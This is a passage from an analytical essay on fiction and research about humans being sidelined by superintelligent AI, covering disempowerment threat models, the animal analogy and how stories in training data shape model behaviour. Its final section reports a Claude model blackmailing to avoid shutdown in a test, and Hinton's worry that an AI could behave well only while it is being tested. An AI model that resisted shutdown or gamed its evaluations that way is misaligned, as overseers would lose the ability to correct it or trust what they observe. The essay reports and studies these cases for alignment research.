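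The figure is good evidence that AI had not yet made most American workers redundant. It doesn't measure how many decisions companies and officials had handed to AI while keeping their staff, and it doesn't rule out a later collapse. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then crash shortly before machines take over the last ones. Healthy wages are therefore consistent with the early stage of the process they describe, but also with their account being wrong.

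Even complete redundancy might not show up in the unemployment rate. In Bostrom's utopia, the rate could be zero because nobody would be looking for a job. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would be a better test of the chain above. "Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

### A Disneyland without children

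In 2002, Bostrom's list of existential risks included one in which evolution gradually erodes what people value. The best-known image of this idea comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he imagined a society with more intricate technology than anything on Earth today, but in which no being was conscious or had any welfare that mattered morally. He called this society, full of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit, "a Disneyland without children".

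The phrase describes the absence of anyone who can feel, which is different from a loss of power. It would not apply to a world of happy, conscious machines that ignored people, or to one of contented people with no influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the passage among earlier work, but their argument does not depend on it, because people could lose their influence to machines whether or not the machines were conscious.

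L Rudolf L, who writes essays and fiction about AI, used the phrase as the title of a short story, *A Disneyland Without Children* (2023). The story came out a year and a half before *Gradual Disempowerment*, but both draw on *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about humanity slowly losing control. Stross's *Accelerando* had already shown an economy too fast for people to take part in, but its refugees survive.

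Two astronauts, Alice and Charlie, reach a planet where they hope to find help against a danger approaching their own. Grey factories cover nearly all the land. There are no lights, radio signals or inhabitants, but streams of lorries cross at junctions without stopping. One lorry runs over the astronauts' first rover by accident. A second rover gets inside a factory and films an endless line of purple plush toys with black bead eyes on a conveyor belt, though there are no children to receive them. Charlie taps a cable and intercepts a polite message from a furniture company offering customer support.

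On a strip of coast, the astronauts find a skeleton and a cabinet of disks. The last item is a video, much of it a series of headlines. AI writes office emails, then runs companies. A chief executive resigns because the job has become pointless. Economic growth reaches 21% a year. A government orders a raid on a company, but the automated police fail to carry it out. During a revolution, crowds try to block the railways, but the trains don't slow down, and the company's AI chief executive cites its duties to shareholders. Farming companies move into industries that use land more efficiently, and people starve. Then the last inhabitant tells the camera that on paper he is "rich beyond all imagination", but he cannot find food.

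That speech conveys absolute disempowerment in a few seconds, and the toys convey the paper's warning about an economy that pursues "human-irrelevant goals" just as quickly. The outside visitors are a good choice because they ask what all this is for, a question the inhabitants could no longer press. They first suspect hidden aliens or a mining outpost, since an industry on this scale seems to need an owner with a purpose.

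The headlines also give a concrete account of how powerful people might lose their positions, which Davidson found lacking in the paper. They include protests, new laws and a revolution, so the story avoids the gap Jedlička found in the paper. But the opposition fails because the author needs an empty planet, so the story illustrates one way resistance could fail without being evidence of how often it would.

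Readers challenged L Rudolf L on the story's economics. One asked who buys the toys if everyone is dead, and why shareholders hadn't sold when they saw where things were heading. He answered that AIs could trade with other AIs in closed loops, each still doing some version of the job it had learned, and that if some shareholders sold, others would buy. He conceded that the toys are hard to explain, and said he had chosen the planet's industries for simplicity, variety and storytelling value. The story also depends on AIs being clever enough to run a planet but not ambitious enough to leave it.

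Unlike a paper, which can state such assumptions and vary them one at a time, a story has to settle them all and hide most of the work to keep the reader interested. L Rudolf L himself remarks that a story about many actors following local incentives sounds deadly dull until somebody finds an image for it.

### Rescue by red tape

His later story "Survival without Dignity" begins with the same kind of institutions, but in it people survive. A man wakes in hospital in January 2045 after twenty-one years in a coma, and a visitor named Anthony cheerfully tells him what he has missed. The man keeps guessing that some catastrophe followed, and he nearly always identifies a real danger but mistakes what came of it.

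AI takes a huge number of jobs in 2027 and 2028. By then the law treats AIs as persons, and companies train them in the Gulf, so threatened workers have them classed as immigrants. Every AI worker must wait for one of 85,000 American work visas a year. AI companions, which have become better company than people, may enter as tourists for 180 days a year, so their owners have to talk to one another for the rest of it. When a superintelligence starts taking the planets apart to collect the sun's energy, California's planning law stops it, because the AI obeys that law and homeowners can object to losing their view. The homeowners are billionaires with holiday homes throughout the solar system, which the government paid for.

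Like the disaster in the other story, this rescue is unplanned. Workers want to keep their jobs and householders want to keep the views from their homes, and these selfish, local motives happen to slow the machines down. Jedlička complains that forecasters leave out opposing forces and events that change the course of history. The satire consists almost entirely of these, including a solar flare that makes large families fashionable. It is partly aimed at readers who find it absurd but have accepted equally smooth chains of events that end in extinction.

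It also shows what people might lose even if they survive. They still have courts, elections and plenty of paperwork, but they understand little of what is happening and live under swarms of warring nanobots, whose reflective bodies have solved climate change as a side effect. Anthony has almost finished when he remembers a pandemic that killed 1.3 billion people, including most of the man's family. It had little to do with AI, and nobody had prepared for it.

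Readers objected that a superintelligence would find a way around a planning law, perhaps by persuading everyone that the new view was prettier. L Rudolf L agreed that this was a good point. He also admitted that he doesn't really explain why his AIs begin to respect the law halfway through, because nobody yet knows how to make them do so. A government trying to copy the rescue would most need to know how to do this.

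## What the eight works have in common and where they differ

In all eight works, something arrives that outdoes people, and they survive it at least for a time. The works differ on what it is and what people lose to it.

| Work | Successor | What humans keep | What they are shut out of | Who tells the story | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines that people select for their usefulness | Food, care and plenty of work | Power | "Cellarius", a newspaper correspondent | Probably a joke, with a serious point about dependence |
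| Bernal, 1929 | Altered humans with linked brains | The earth, health and the arts | Power, and knowledge of their keepers | Bernal himself | People must decide whether they want the future they can foresee |
| Lem, 1973–81 | Military computers that outgrow their purpose | Governments, jobs and wars | Understanding, and most of the machines' attention | The machine and its human editors | Humans are an accident, and human reason is not the highest kind |
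| Vinge, 1986–93 | Superhuman minds of any origin | An empty Earth in the novel, perhaps kind treatment in the essay | Understanding | A narrator who follows a detective; Vinge himself in the essay | Nobody can foresee life among greater minds |
| Chiang, 2000 | Genetically altered humans | Abundance, families and journals | Understanding and original research | The editor of a scientific journal | Left to the reader; perhaps how people defend work that others have overtaken |
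| Khan, 2015 | A superintelligence without human features | Not stated | Understanding and attention | Khan, in a letter | Better metaphors would help people prepare |
| Bostrom, 2024 | Machines that do whatever people ask | Wealth, health, pleasure and company | Useful work | An invented older Bostrom, his students and two fables | People should think about what to live for once nobody needs them |
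| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Institutions that run on AI | Possibly wealth and culture, for a time | Influence over the economy, the state and culture | The researchers, in an academic paper | People could lose control without any machine rebelling |

People live comfortably in at least four of these futures, so hardship can't be the authors' main complaint.

### How the stories persuade

Most of these authors had to make readers believe in a mind greater than any author could describe, and they usually did it by describing what surrounds that mind.

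The simplest way to convey the gap between humans and a superintelligence is to use large numbers. Lem has a sentence that takes 135 years to say, and Vinge has a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. These figures make the gap feel hopeless, but they measure only length and speed. Pocket calculators have been far faster than people at arithmetic for half a century without gaining power over anyone. Khan calls her machine "billions of times smarter" than any human in one passage and "hundreds of thousands of times more intelligent" in another. The two figures differ by a factor of thousands, but a reader hardly notices because intelligence has no unit for checking either one.

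A story written as a fictional document makes its claims more subtly. Chiang's editor writes as if every subscriber already knew about metahumans, and never argues that they are possible. Readers who would dispute that claim in a forecast may accept it without question as background. They may also feel reassured, because a world that still has journals seems not to have gone too badly wrong.

Creve, Brierson and Chiang's editor each understand a little of what has happened, and readers judge the depth of the successor's mind by how baffled these characters are. That works well in a story, but bafflement is poor evidence, because a student who can't follow a lecture may have a brilliant lecturer or a confused one. Lem gives readers stronger evidence when Honest Annie keeps working without electricity. Annie's silence also makes it seem deeper than any speech Lem could have written for it,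 even though a broken machine would be silent too.

Butler calls for war on the machines, Khan tells her correspondent to prepare, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend policies. These direct appeals imply that readers still have some influence and are not yet bystanders, whereas an editorial from the future implies that their chance to act has passed.

### Litter in the meadow

*Roadside Picnic* (Strugatsky and Strugatsky, 1972), a Soviet novel that is not one of the eight works, has the best-known image of people puzzling over what a greater mind has left behind. Visitors from space have stopped on Earth and gone, leaving six Zones full of strange and often deadly objects. A scientist named Valentine Pilman compares the visit to a picnic. Young people drive into a meadow, light fires, play music and leave in the morning. The animals and insects that hid all night then come out and find old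 spark plugs, rags, burnt-out bulbs and a monkey wrench.

Campbell (2024), in *Roadside Picnic Cold War Anxieties and Cultural Legacies*, reads the visit as a picture of a universe indifferent to human existence, in which the visitors stopped briefly on their way to somewhere more important. Chiang's scientists are better off because the metahumans wrote their papers to be read, while the visitors didn't mean their litter to be studied. People could learn something about materials from the litter, but nothing about where the visitors were going.

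People in the novel find uses for some of the objects, and smugglers called stalkers risk their lives to fetch them for the black market. A person can use an object without understanding it, just as a beetle can shelter under a bottle cap.

But the picnic is only Pilman's guess. Lem, who wrote an afterword for the 1977 German edition, preferred the explanation that an unmanned ship carrying samples of alien technology broke up before it could deliver them. On that reading, the litter was meant as a gift. The people in the Zones can't tell whether the visitors were careless or their generosity went wrong, so they can only infer from the litter that the visitors didn't care about them.

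### The animal analogy as an argument

Pilman's comparison is fair in an important respect, because humans had no part in making the visitors and no warning that they were coming. Humans do have a part in making AI, and they have warning of its arrival.

The usual argument is that humans largely decide what happens to other animals because humans are far more intelligent. A superintelligence would surpass humans by as much or more, so it would decide what happens to humans.

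However, ants did not make humans. People made dogs, in a sense, by breeding wolves, but people were cleverer than the wolves. With AI, the makers are less clever than what they make, and they can choose what to reward and what to test. No animal has been in that position, so the analogy can't show that the makers must fail. Natural selection is a closer precedent. It shaped human minds to leave descendants and ended up with a species that invented contraception, which is a good warning about training a mind by its results. Unlike natural selection, though, engineers can look ahead to some extent.

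Unlike ants, people can also set terms in advance, by refusing to build a machine or building it only on certain conditions. Those conditions still have to hold once the other party is stronger, and relations between human groups are a better guide to this than ants are. In New Zealand, where Butler lived, the British Crown promised Māori in the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 that they would keep their lands. In July 1863, a month after Butler's letter appeared, British troops invaded the Waikato, and the government later confiscated more than a million acres there. The British were better armed than the Māori, not more intelligent. Māori tribes have won compensation under the treaty since the 1990s, but they waited more than a century and needed a government willing to honour the promise.

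The analogy also leaves out how differently people treat animals of similar intelligence. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, but people eat pigs and keep dogs as pets. An author who compares humans to dogs rather than ants has therefore more or less chosen a comfortable ending, since the difference in intelligence is compatible with either outcome.

The cleverer side also doesn't always get its way. In Liu Cixin's Chinese novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), technologically superior aliens tell humanity that people are bugs. A policeman takes two despairing scientists to see a swarm of locusts and points out that people have fought insects for thousands of years without getting rid of them. This is a good answer to fatalism but not much of a comfort, because locusts survive by laying enormous numbers of eggs, and people want more than the survival of their species.

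Some conclusions hold despite these objections. One party can determine another's fate without hating it, as drivers do when they run over hedgehogs, and the weaker party may never understand why. If the gap between them is wide enough and the weaker party has secured no protection in advance, its fate depends on what the stronger one wants and on whether both want the same land, energy or materials. The comparison gives no reason to expect either kindness or cruelty, and it doesn't show that anyone will build a superintelligent machine.

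### Geoffrey Hinton's animals

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has brought the animal analogy to a wide audience. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) ("What If the Future of AI Is to Be Like a Mother") reports his appearances at a science festival in Tenerife that October. He said that machines might come to understand things that human brains can't, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. He also said that people don't grant chickens rights because they think themselves cleverer than chickens, and he repeated his comparison of AI to a tiger cub.

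The comparison with rats is about understanding, while the one with chickens is about morality. Hinton questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more rights, because humans may not remain the most intelligent. Anyone who defends chicken farming by saying that chickens are stupid will find it awkward to object when a cleverer machine applies the same rule to people. This is an argument about consistency, not a prediction of what the machine will do.

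The tiger cub is in some ways a better comparison than the ant, because its owner raises it and has time to act before it grows up. Most owners would be wise to give it away. Hinton thinks people can't give up AI because it offers too many benefits, so he proposes the relationship between a mother and her baby instead. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he offers this as a model of less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones. A baby controls its mother by crying, because she has an instinct to respond. She may long to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct, since she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton hopes that a machine able to rewrite its own code would likewise choose to keep its concern for people.

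Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts makes ingenious use of Bostrom's point that a machine will protect whatever goal it already has. But humans would have to get that goal right first, whereas evolution gave mothers their instincts without any help from babies. Humans would also need to check that they had succeeded. Hinton warns of a "Volkswagen effect", in which an AI that recognised a test could behave well only while the test lasted. The name refers to the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. He called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

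Even if Hinton's idea worked, people would have only the narrow control of a baby, which can get itself fed but doesn't decide where the family lives. In one of his slides, Hinton hoped that AIs would want people to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Those people would have a loving carer and very little power, much as Butler promised for life under the machines.

Hinton also describes AI in ways that seem to conflict. He told an interviewer that humanity is creating beings of a different kind, according to Infobae's *El 'padrino de la IA' advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) ("The 'Godfather of AI' Warns about the Development of This Technology"). In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he says that today's models are already conscious and that things that aren't biological can be "other beings like us". Both could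 be true if AIs share consciousness with people but not much else. In that case, people couldn't count on AIs having anything like a mother's feelings unless someone had built those feelings in.

### Attention, comfort and credit

Hinton wants a superintelligence to care intensely about people, while Golem's listeners are safe partly because it doesn't care that much about them. How people have treated wild animals suggests that neither attention nor indifference is reliably safer. On land, people have harmed wild species most by taking their habitat for farms and towns, usually without any interest in the animals. At sea, they have done the most harm by fishing, which targets the animals themselves.

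Indifference is safest when the successor needs little that people need. Golem occupies a building and then leaves, but Stross's Vile Offspring want the planets. Interest in people is safest when the motive is good. A bad motive can be worse than neglect, as it might be for Bernal's human subjects. Someone who knew nothing about a machine's motives might reasonably prefer it to stay far away and ignore people, but people might have no more say over its distance than over its motives.

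The works also differ on whether comfort is enough. The writer of Butler's Erewhonian treatise says people must choose between "much present suffering", if they give up their machines, and gradually sinking to the rank of beasts. He fears that most will choose comfort. Bostrom is much more willing to accept a comfortable life without a practical role, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep their influence.

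Part of this disagreement is about facts. Kulveit and colleagues expect people without influence to be at risk of losing their comforts too, while Bostrom supposes that the machines keep providing generously for people. If he is right, the remaining dispute is whether influence is worth having for its own sake. Most people have almost no say in how their country is run and don't consider this a tragedy, but they would mind losing the means to change the government, even if they were happy with the current one.

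The hardest disagreement to settle is whether humanity can take credit for discoveries made by the minds that succeed it. Bernal thought that "the humanity that counts" might seem to change all together, which would make its later discoveries human ones. That seems right for a scientist who joined a compound mind and remembered his earlier life, but a farmer left behind on earth could call the discoveries human only in a loose sense, since he had no part in them.

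Causing something isn't enough to earn credit for it. The first fish on land get no credit for the moon landings, though they were among the distant causes. Makers have a better claim if their successor does well at something they intended. Golem's builders wanted a strategist, so they can't take much credit for its philosophy. *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, an encyclopedia article, groups Golem with the computer in Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", which outlives humanity while working on a problem that people had given it. The computer's eventual answer seems more like a human achievement than anything Golem thinks of, because people asked the question and wanted to know the answer.

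Some people have sided with the successor without asking whether humans could claim its achievements as their own. The magazine Arc quotes Yudkowsky's early remark that if it came down to "Us or Them, I'm with Them", made when he didn't know whether a singularity would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms. He later concluded that a superintelligence without human values would kill everyone by default. But even if the successor did splendid things that people could fairly call their own, they would still have reason to object if it pushed them aside, just as a father can be proud of a brilliant daughter who has taken his house and still want it back.

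### How typical the eight are

The eight works are neither a random sample nor independent of one another. Khan took most of her images from Bostrom, Vinge built on Good, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom. When the works agree, it may be because one writer had read another.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, has a wider scope. Besides ease and obsolescence, it pairs three other hopes with fears. People hope to live for ever but fear becoming more machine than human. They hope to have every desire met but fear becoming estranged from one another, and they hope for power over their enemies but fear an uprising by their own machines. In each pair, achieving the hope helps create the conditions for the fear.

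Several of the eight works fit this scheme easily. Bostrom and Kulveit and colleagues write about ease and obsolescence, and Bernal's brains in cylinders fit the pair of long life and lost humanity. But in all four pairs the machine does something for people or to them, so Honest Annie and Khan's hurricane have no obvious place. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that stories about a machine with no interest in people are less common than the others, since broad categories can hide such stories.

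A UK poll of 1,078 people, taken before ChatGPT existed, also gives some support for pairing ease with obsolescence. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports that 53% of respondents had heard of the ease scenario and 55% of obsolescence, compared with 44% for an uprising. Ease excited 29% and worried 13%, while obsolescence excited 8% and worried 51%, although both descriptions involve machines doing more of what people do now. The comparison is rough because the obsolescence question mentioned friendships and over-reliance as well as jobs, which the researchers admit was an oversight.

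About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. "Who is going to ask me?" one wrote. Many people evidently felt like bystanders already. Those who explained why mostly mentioned companies, governments and experts, or said that nobody could stop technology.

Cave and Dihal drew the hopes and fears they describe from English-language Western works. Seven of the eight works here also first appeared in English, and the other in Polish. A review described in the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts Western stories, which often show aggressive machines like the Terminator, with Japanese fiction, which more often shows a friend or a tool. Its Japanese example is Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who looks after an unlucky schoolboy. Doraemon is far more capable than the boy, yet the story centres on the boy's small troubles.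 Cave, Coughlan and Dihal likewise report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. In their own poll, the idea of AI as a perfect friend worried 30% of British respondents and excited 11%.

The researchers then ran a project on how different cultures imagine AI, from 2018 to 2022. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, its funders included DeepMind's ethics group, so an AI company helped pay for research on what people hope and fear from AI. The resulting book, Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2024), goes region by region, and its publisher complains in the book's description that Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI well beyond the English-speaking West. The book has 25 chapters, according to *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, a review from Hanoi by Ho and Hoang (2024).

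Attitudes to machines don't divide neatly between a fearful West and an approving Asia. Liu's aliens are as contemptuous of people as anything in Hollywood. But some older stories about artificial beings are hardly about who will dominate. In the *Liezi*, an ancient Chinese text, a craftsman named Yanshi presents a king with a singing, dancing figure so lifelike that it winks at the royal concubines. The furious king is about to have Yanshi executed, but he stops worrying when the craftsman takes the figure apart and shows him that it is a machine made of leather, wood and glue.

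## What imagined futures can and cannot show about risk

None of the futures in the eight works has happened, so none is evidence of what machines will do. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that stories mislead even people who don't believe them. More than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People treated the films as something like history rather than prophecy, as if the war in *The Terminator* had really happened on another planet much like Earth.

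Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself, when discussing Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Someone told him that Vinge didn't seem to expect links between brains and computers to make people much cleverer, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the travellers, isn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was making excuses for a fictional character. Tunç's limits might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected, but the plot also required them, to keep Tunç from solving the murder too soon.

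### Five likely steps

A novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can say "I don't know" or give one outcome 30% and another 20%. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero creeps through an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Each choice a novelist makes adds a detail that could turn out otherwise. Readers then put all the choices under a short label, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", and treat them as a single claim.

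Extra detail makes a prediction less likely to come true, but it can make the prediction feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations would happen that year. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

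The same thing can happen with the chain of events in which a government stops needing its taxpayers. It has five steps, from firms replacing their staff to strikes that stop nothing. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. A reader who found every step likely may finish the story feeling about 70% sure of the ending, which is four times too sure.

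The words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" are essential. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, for about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and 50% was probably too low for the later stages, because a candidate who had survived the early ones would have proved stronger than he looked. If the 70% figures describe each step on its own, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from zero, if the steps never all happen together, to 70%, if they always do.

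The 17% is also the chance of only one route by which people might lose control of their government. If there is a 30% chance that they lose control in some other way when the chain breaks, the total chance is about 42%. So the low probability of a particular plot is a poor reason to dismiss the danger it illustrates.

Yudkowsky thinks the greater harm from stories is that they influence which questions people ask. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Picking out one future from 2^100 takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the possibilities to four. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all of this narrowing. The film also suggests a long war between two armies, so its viewers are less likely to think of a machine that wins without a fight, or of the many kinds of mind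 an AI might have.

Serious books can have the same effect. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one academic praised the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books. The academic said they make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

### Uses that need no forecast

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) accuses most speculation on AI of charlatanism and religious longing, and finds much science fiction badly written. Grba thinks careful readers can still use stories about AI as thought experiments about politics and the human condition, but not as valid foresight, because the stories were written as drama for a popular audience.

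A thought experiment can expose an assumption. Anyone who orders a machine cleverer than its makers assumes that it will still obey, and Lem's generals make this assumption easy to see by acting on it. L Rudolf L's readers found one of his assumptions when they asked who was buying the plush toys. A policy paper could contain the same gap, but readers are less likely to notice it there, because the phrase "continued economic activity" can appear in a paper without a description of any customers.

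A story can also show that an outcome is coherent. One consistent account of people losing control without a machine rebelling, however unlikely, refutes the claim that this can't happen. But the account has to be consistent, and audiences easily miss inconsistencies. *The Matrix* was a great success even though its machines use humans as a power supply. Humans give off no more energy than they get from food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

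Finally, readers can use stories to test what they value, by changing one detail and seeing whether their judgment changes. If the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo would have no complaint once their keepers were honest, then the secrecy was the problem. The author still influences the reader's judgment by choosing which characters to show, so it helps to imagine how both a contented inhabitant and a restless one would describe the zoo.

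Any of these tasks can be started without a probability, but only the test of values can be finished without one. If keeping people in a secret zoo is wrong, it is wrong whether or not anyone ever builds one. But a coherent future may be too unlikely to worry about, and an assumption exposed by a story may turn out to be true. Decisions also require probabilities. A government choosing between flood defences and AI inspectors needs to know how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be, and stories can help only with the second. Stories are least reliable about how a superintelligence would achieve its goals because, as Vinge argued, writers can't predict what a mind much better than their own would do.

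### Prophets with something to sell

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, is more concerned with who uses these stories. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that talk of godlike machines is "a strategy for power". He says it makes the machines seem inevitable, so people stop asking whether anyone should build them, and their builders seem like the only people who can protect everyone from them.

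He points out that people have been predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. That is soon enough to justify huge investment now, but it leaves years before anyone has to answer for the prediction. The investment then helps the prediction come true by drawing money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. He writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". His best example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned.

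The complaint about inevitability is fair to Sutton and to parts of Vinge's essay, but not to Butler, whose Erewhonians destroy their machines, or to Bernal, who leaves the choice open. Bystander stories are still biased toward inevitability, because they usually begin after the important decisions and readers never see anyone make them. Chiang's editor, for example, doesn't mention any debate about whether to allow the gene therapy.

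Some people may benefit from warnings about superintelligence, which is a reason to check the warnings but doesn't show that they are false. O'Sullivan concedes that abstract reasoning about superintelligence clarified questions of control that later helped more practical work on safety. He also suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they release a system and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, measures that many people who fear superintelligence also want.

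O'Sullivan's other charge is that the imagined future draws attention away from people AI already harms. He describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices plan their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and badly paid moderators who look at images of abuse all day so that software can learn to filter out such images. He says governments focus on hypothetical systems instead. His evidence for this is mixed. President Trump had revoked one of his examples, an American executive order, eleven months before the essay appeared. Another example, the EU's AI Act, does try to regulate present harms, as he admits.

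### Testing the distraction

The charge of distraction is older than O'Sullivan's essay. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Two political scientists in Zurich tested the editorial's psychological claim, that talk of doomsday distracts people from present risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI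 was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. If doomsday stories distract people, the group that saw the doomsday headlines should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of doomsday headlines on | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
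| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures for existential harm and the February figure for immediate harm remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The one result that looks like distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, is just short of significant after that correction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

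This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about biased software or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence against O'Sullivan, who worries mostly about governments and funders. A person can rate both dangers highly, but a parliament has to divide its time between them. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not of forty years of films. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

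Doomsday stories may not hold attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They blame this partly on people's reluctance to think about death, and partly on stories that people can't relate to their own lives. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, a finding they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, a story about no longer being needed may worry people more than one about everybody dying, because most readers have jobs or friendships they could lose.

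### Stories as training data

Butler wrote for colonists and Chiang for scientists, and neither could have foreseen that companies would use stories like theirs to train machines. If Marks et al. are right about how models learn characters, stories about murderous machines may teach AIs to misbehave. This would happen mainly in pretraining, when models learn to predict text, before their makers train them to be helpful and safe.

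Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. For the remaining two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

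The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with one good and one bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Of these situations, 2,671 were similar to ones covered in the invented documents. The other 1,503 were drawn from a textbook and tested whether the lesson carried over to other situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

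| Training text | Covered situations | Textbook situations | Covered situations, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

For the last column, the researchers also told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Before further training, what people write about AI clearly made a difference, and adding good examples helped much more than leaving out writing about AI. That should reassure anyone who writes warnings about AI, because developers can add good examples without deleting the warnings.

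Oddly, the model in the third row, which was trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, started out worst but finished better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. Timing also matters, since models given the same sort of documents only near the end of pretraining still chose badly about 42% of the time after further training, against 34% for the ordinary model. Nobody yet knows whether, in general, training on dark stories makes a model worse.

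These experiments have other limits. A multiple-choice answer shows what a model picks from a list, and the models were too small for tests that required carrying out a plan. Training was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The further training was also simpler than what leading companies use.

Most of the invented documents were short and factual in tone, though some were passages of science fiction. The models improved far less when the researchers instead used long stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Perhaps too much of a novel is unrelated to the lesson, or perhaps a small model can't apply a lesson from a novel to the design of its successor.

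Anthropic had more success with stories. In an earlier test, one of its Claude models had often used blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think the model mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do, most likely because it had learned from science fiction. They trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of them narrated the AI's reasons as well as its actions, which may be why they worked better than the new *Huckleberry Finn*.

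The result supports using good stories as a remedy, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, just as aspirin's relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and they tested only a limited set of situations.

### Whether bystander stories matter to machines

Tice and colleagues used test situations involving deception, power-seeking, flattery and similar faults, so their results apply to stories about misbehaving AI but not directly to stories in which people become irrelevant. The obedient machines in "Gradual Disempowerment" could choose well in every test situation while people lost control of the economy.

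Stories can affect a model's behavior even when they contain no evil AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories whose characters were all human. In 100 of them, a helpful person is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, models picked up habits mainly from characters who resembled an AI assistant. They copied a helpful character about half the time and a dismissive one about a tenth of the time.

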